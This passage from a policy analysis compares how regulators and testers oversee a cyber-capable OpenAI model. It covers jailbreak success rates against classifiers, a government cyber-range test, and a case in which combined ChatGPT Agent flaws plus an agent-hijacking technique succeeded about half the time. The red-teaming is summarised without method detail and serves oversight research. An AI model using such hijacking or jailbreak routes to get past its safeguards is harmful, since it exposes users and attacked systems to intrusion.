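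| Chinese filing | A company offering a public chatbot in mainland China shows that its answers are acceptable | The chatbot, and explanations of its data and algorithms | Before a full launch | Name of the service only | Refusal or suspension | Done: no known filing. Possible: a content test if OpenAI applied. Unknown: how Astra would score |

Only the EU AI Act lets officials test Astra for dangerous cyber capabilities without OpenAI's consent. The Commission has not announced any such test.

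### What falls between the instruments

No official has to decide whether OpenAI's standard is right. An Illinois auditor and California's attorney general would mainly hold the company to its own framework. The NSA's own threshold is for capability, so a designation wouldn't show whether the safeguards are adequate. The Commission could ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable but doesn't have to, and the Code of Practice lets OpenAI choose the criteria.

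*Path to Astra* doesn't specify how many successful attacks would be too many. Suppose 8.5% of jailbreak attempts get past the model, as in OpenAI's test, and the classifiers independently catch 95% of those. About four attempts in 1,000 would succeed, and an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 160 tries. People at OpenAI judge whether that rate is low enough for a model that can break into hardened systems, and the same people write the standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework in August, while it was preparing Astra for release.

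Findings can't correct the public evidence while they stay confidential. OpenAI's leaders relied on an internal Safeguards Report, which the public card only summarises. The AI Office should have a Model Report, and the NSA may have classified results. No outsider is known to have seen all three. The NSA's benchmark might settle whether OpenAI or Irregular is right about hardened targets, but the public would still see two conflicting accounts. The NSA might also have found a weakness in the safeguards, and OpenAI could have fixed it without changing the published evidence.

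The evidence on Astra also became dated quickly. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the card about always-on agents that run on Astra, which give it more time to act than a chat does. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

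A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and the versions it tested lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. The result therefore doesn't show that the public GPT-6.2 Astra is unsafe. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports OpenAI's statement that it had released the public version two weeks earlier with stricter limits. But the 91.5% refusal rate and AISI's 29.2% may not apply to the newer model. GPT-6.2 Astra needs its own transparency report in California if it counts as new or substantially modified. It is less clear whether a company must publish one when it loosens a filter or admits more people to Daybreak Blue, although either could change the risk more than a small update to the model would.

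Most of these checks also come after the developer has started using the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out Critical capabilities, based on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The company had also paused some training for two weeks, but none of the nine instruments is known to have required that. The system card appeared 27 days after the first announcement. In the meantime, California's confidential summaries could have covered Astra's internal use, but they are periodic and could have arrived after the riskiest work. The EU's Model Report is due only at release.

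A finding under one instrument has no automatic effect under another. AISI's attack rate doesn't oblige the Commission to open an evaluation, though the EU's scientific panel could cite it in an alert. California's attorney general could use it as evidence, but OpenAI had already described AISI's attacks in its card, so it would be hard to argue that the company hid the problem. Even close allies don't treat each other's tests as interchangeable, as the White House's September request to keep new models from AISI showed.

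### Where the instruments help one another

AISI can design a difficult test and publish its findings, but it can't demand the released version with every safeguard switched on. The Commission can, but it has less experience of testing. The Commission could rerun AISI's scenario on the product customers use and compare the two rates, which would show what share of attacks the safeguards stop, a figure that is currently missing.

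Public documents and inspections also complement each other. Because OpenAI published the 91.5% figure, an auditor with access to its records could check which checkpoint produced it and whether the company had discarded worse runs. AISI couldn't learn this by testing the model again. If the figure was false, the attorney general or the FTC could investigate OpenAI for publishing it.

Bank supervisors can reduce the damage even if OpenAI's claim is wrong. The catastrophes in OpenAI's threat model include a major intrusion into international financial systems. A supervisor can't verify Astra's safeguards, but it can check whether a bank would detect an intruder and recover. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

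The three state laws overlap most, since they ask for nearly the same framework and report. Complying with all three takes a developer little extra work if one document can satisfy them, but three states reading the same document aren't three independent checks. Capability tests overlap too. OpenAI, Irregular and AISI have all tested Astra's hacking ability, and the NSA may have as well. Repeated tests can expose mistakes like the set-up error in Zero Energy. But OpenAI already concedes that Astra is dangerous without safeguards, so testing the unprotected model again would add less than testing the complete product. Among outsiders, only the four companies that worked with OpenAI are known to have tested the safeguards against cyber misuse.

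An earlier government test uncovered an attack that the testers would probably have missed if they had tested only the model or only the software around it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's testing unit, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer. The testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the full attack worked about half the time.
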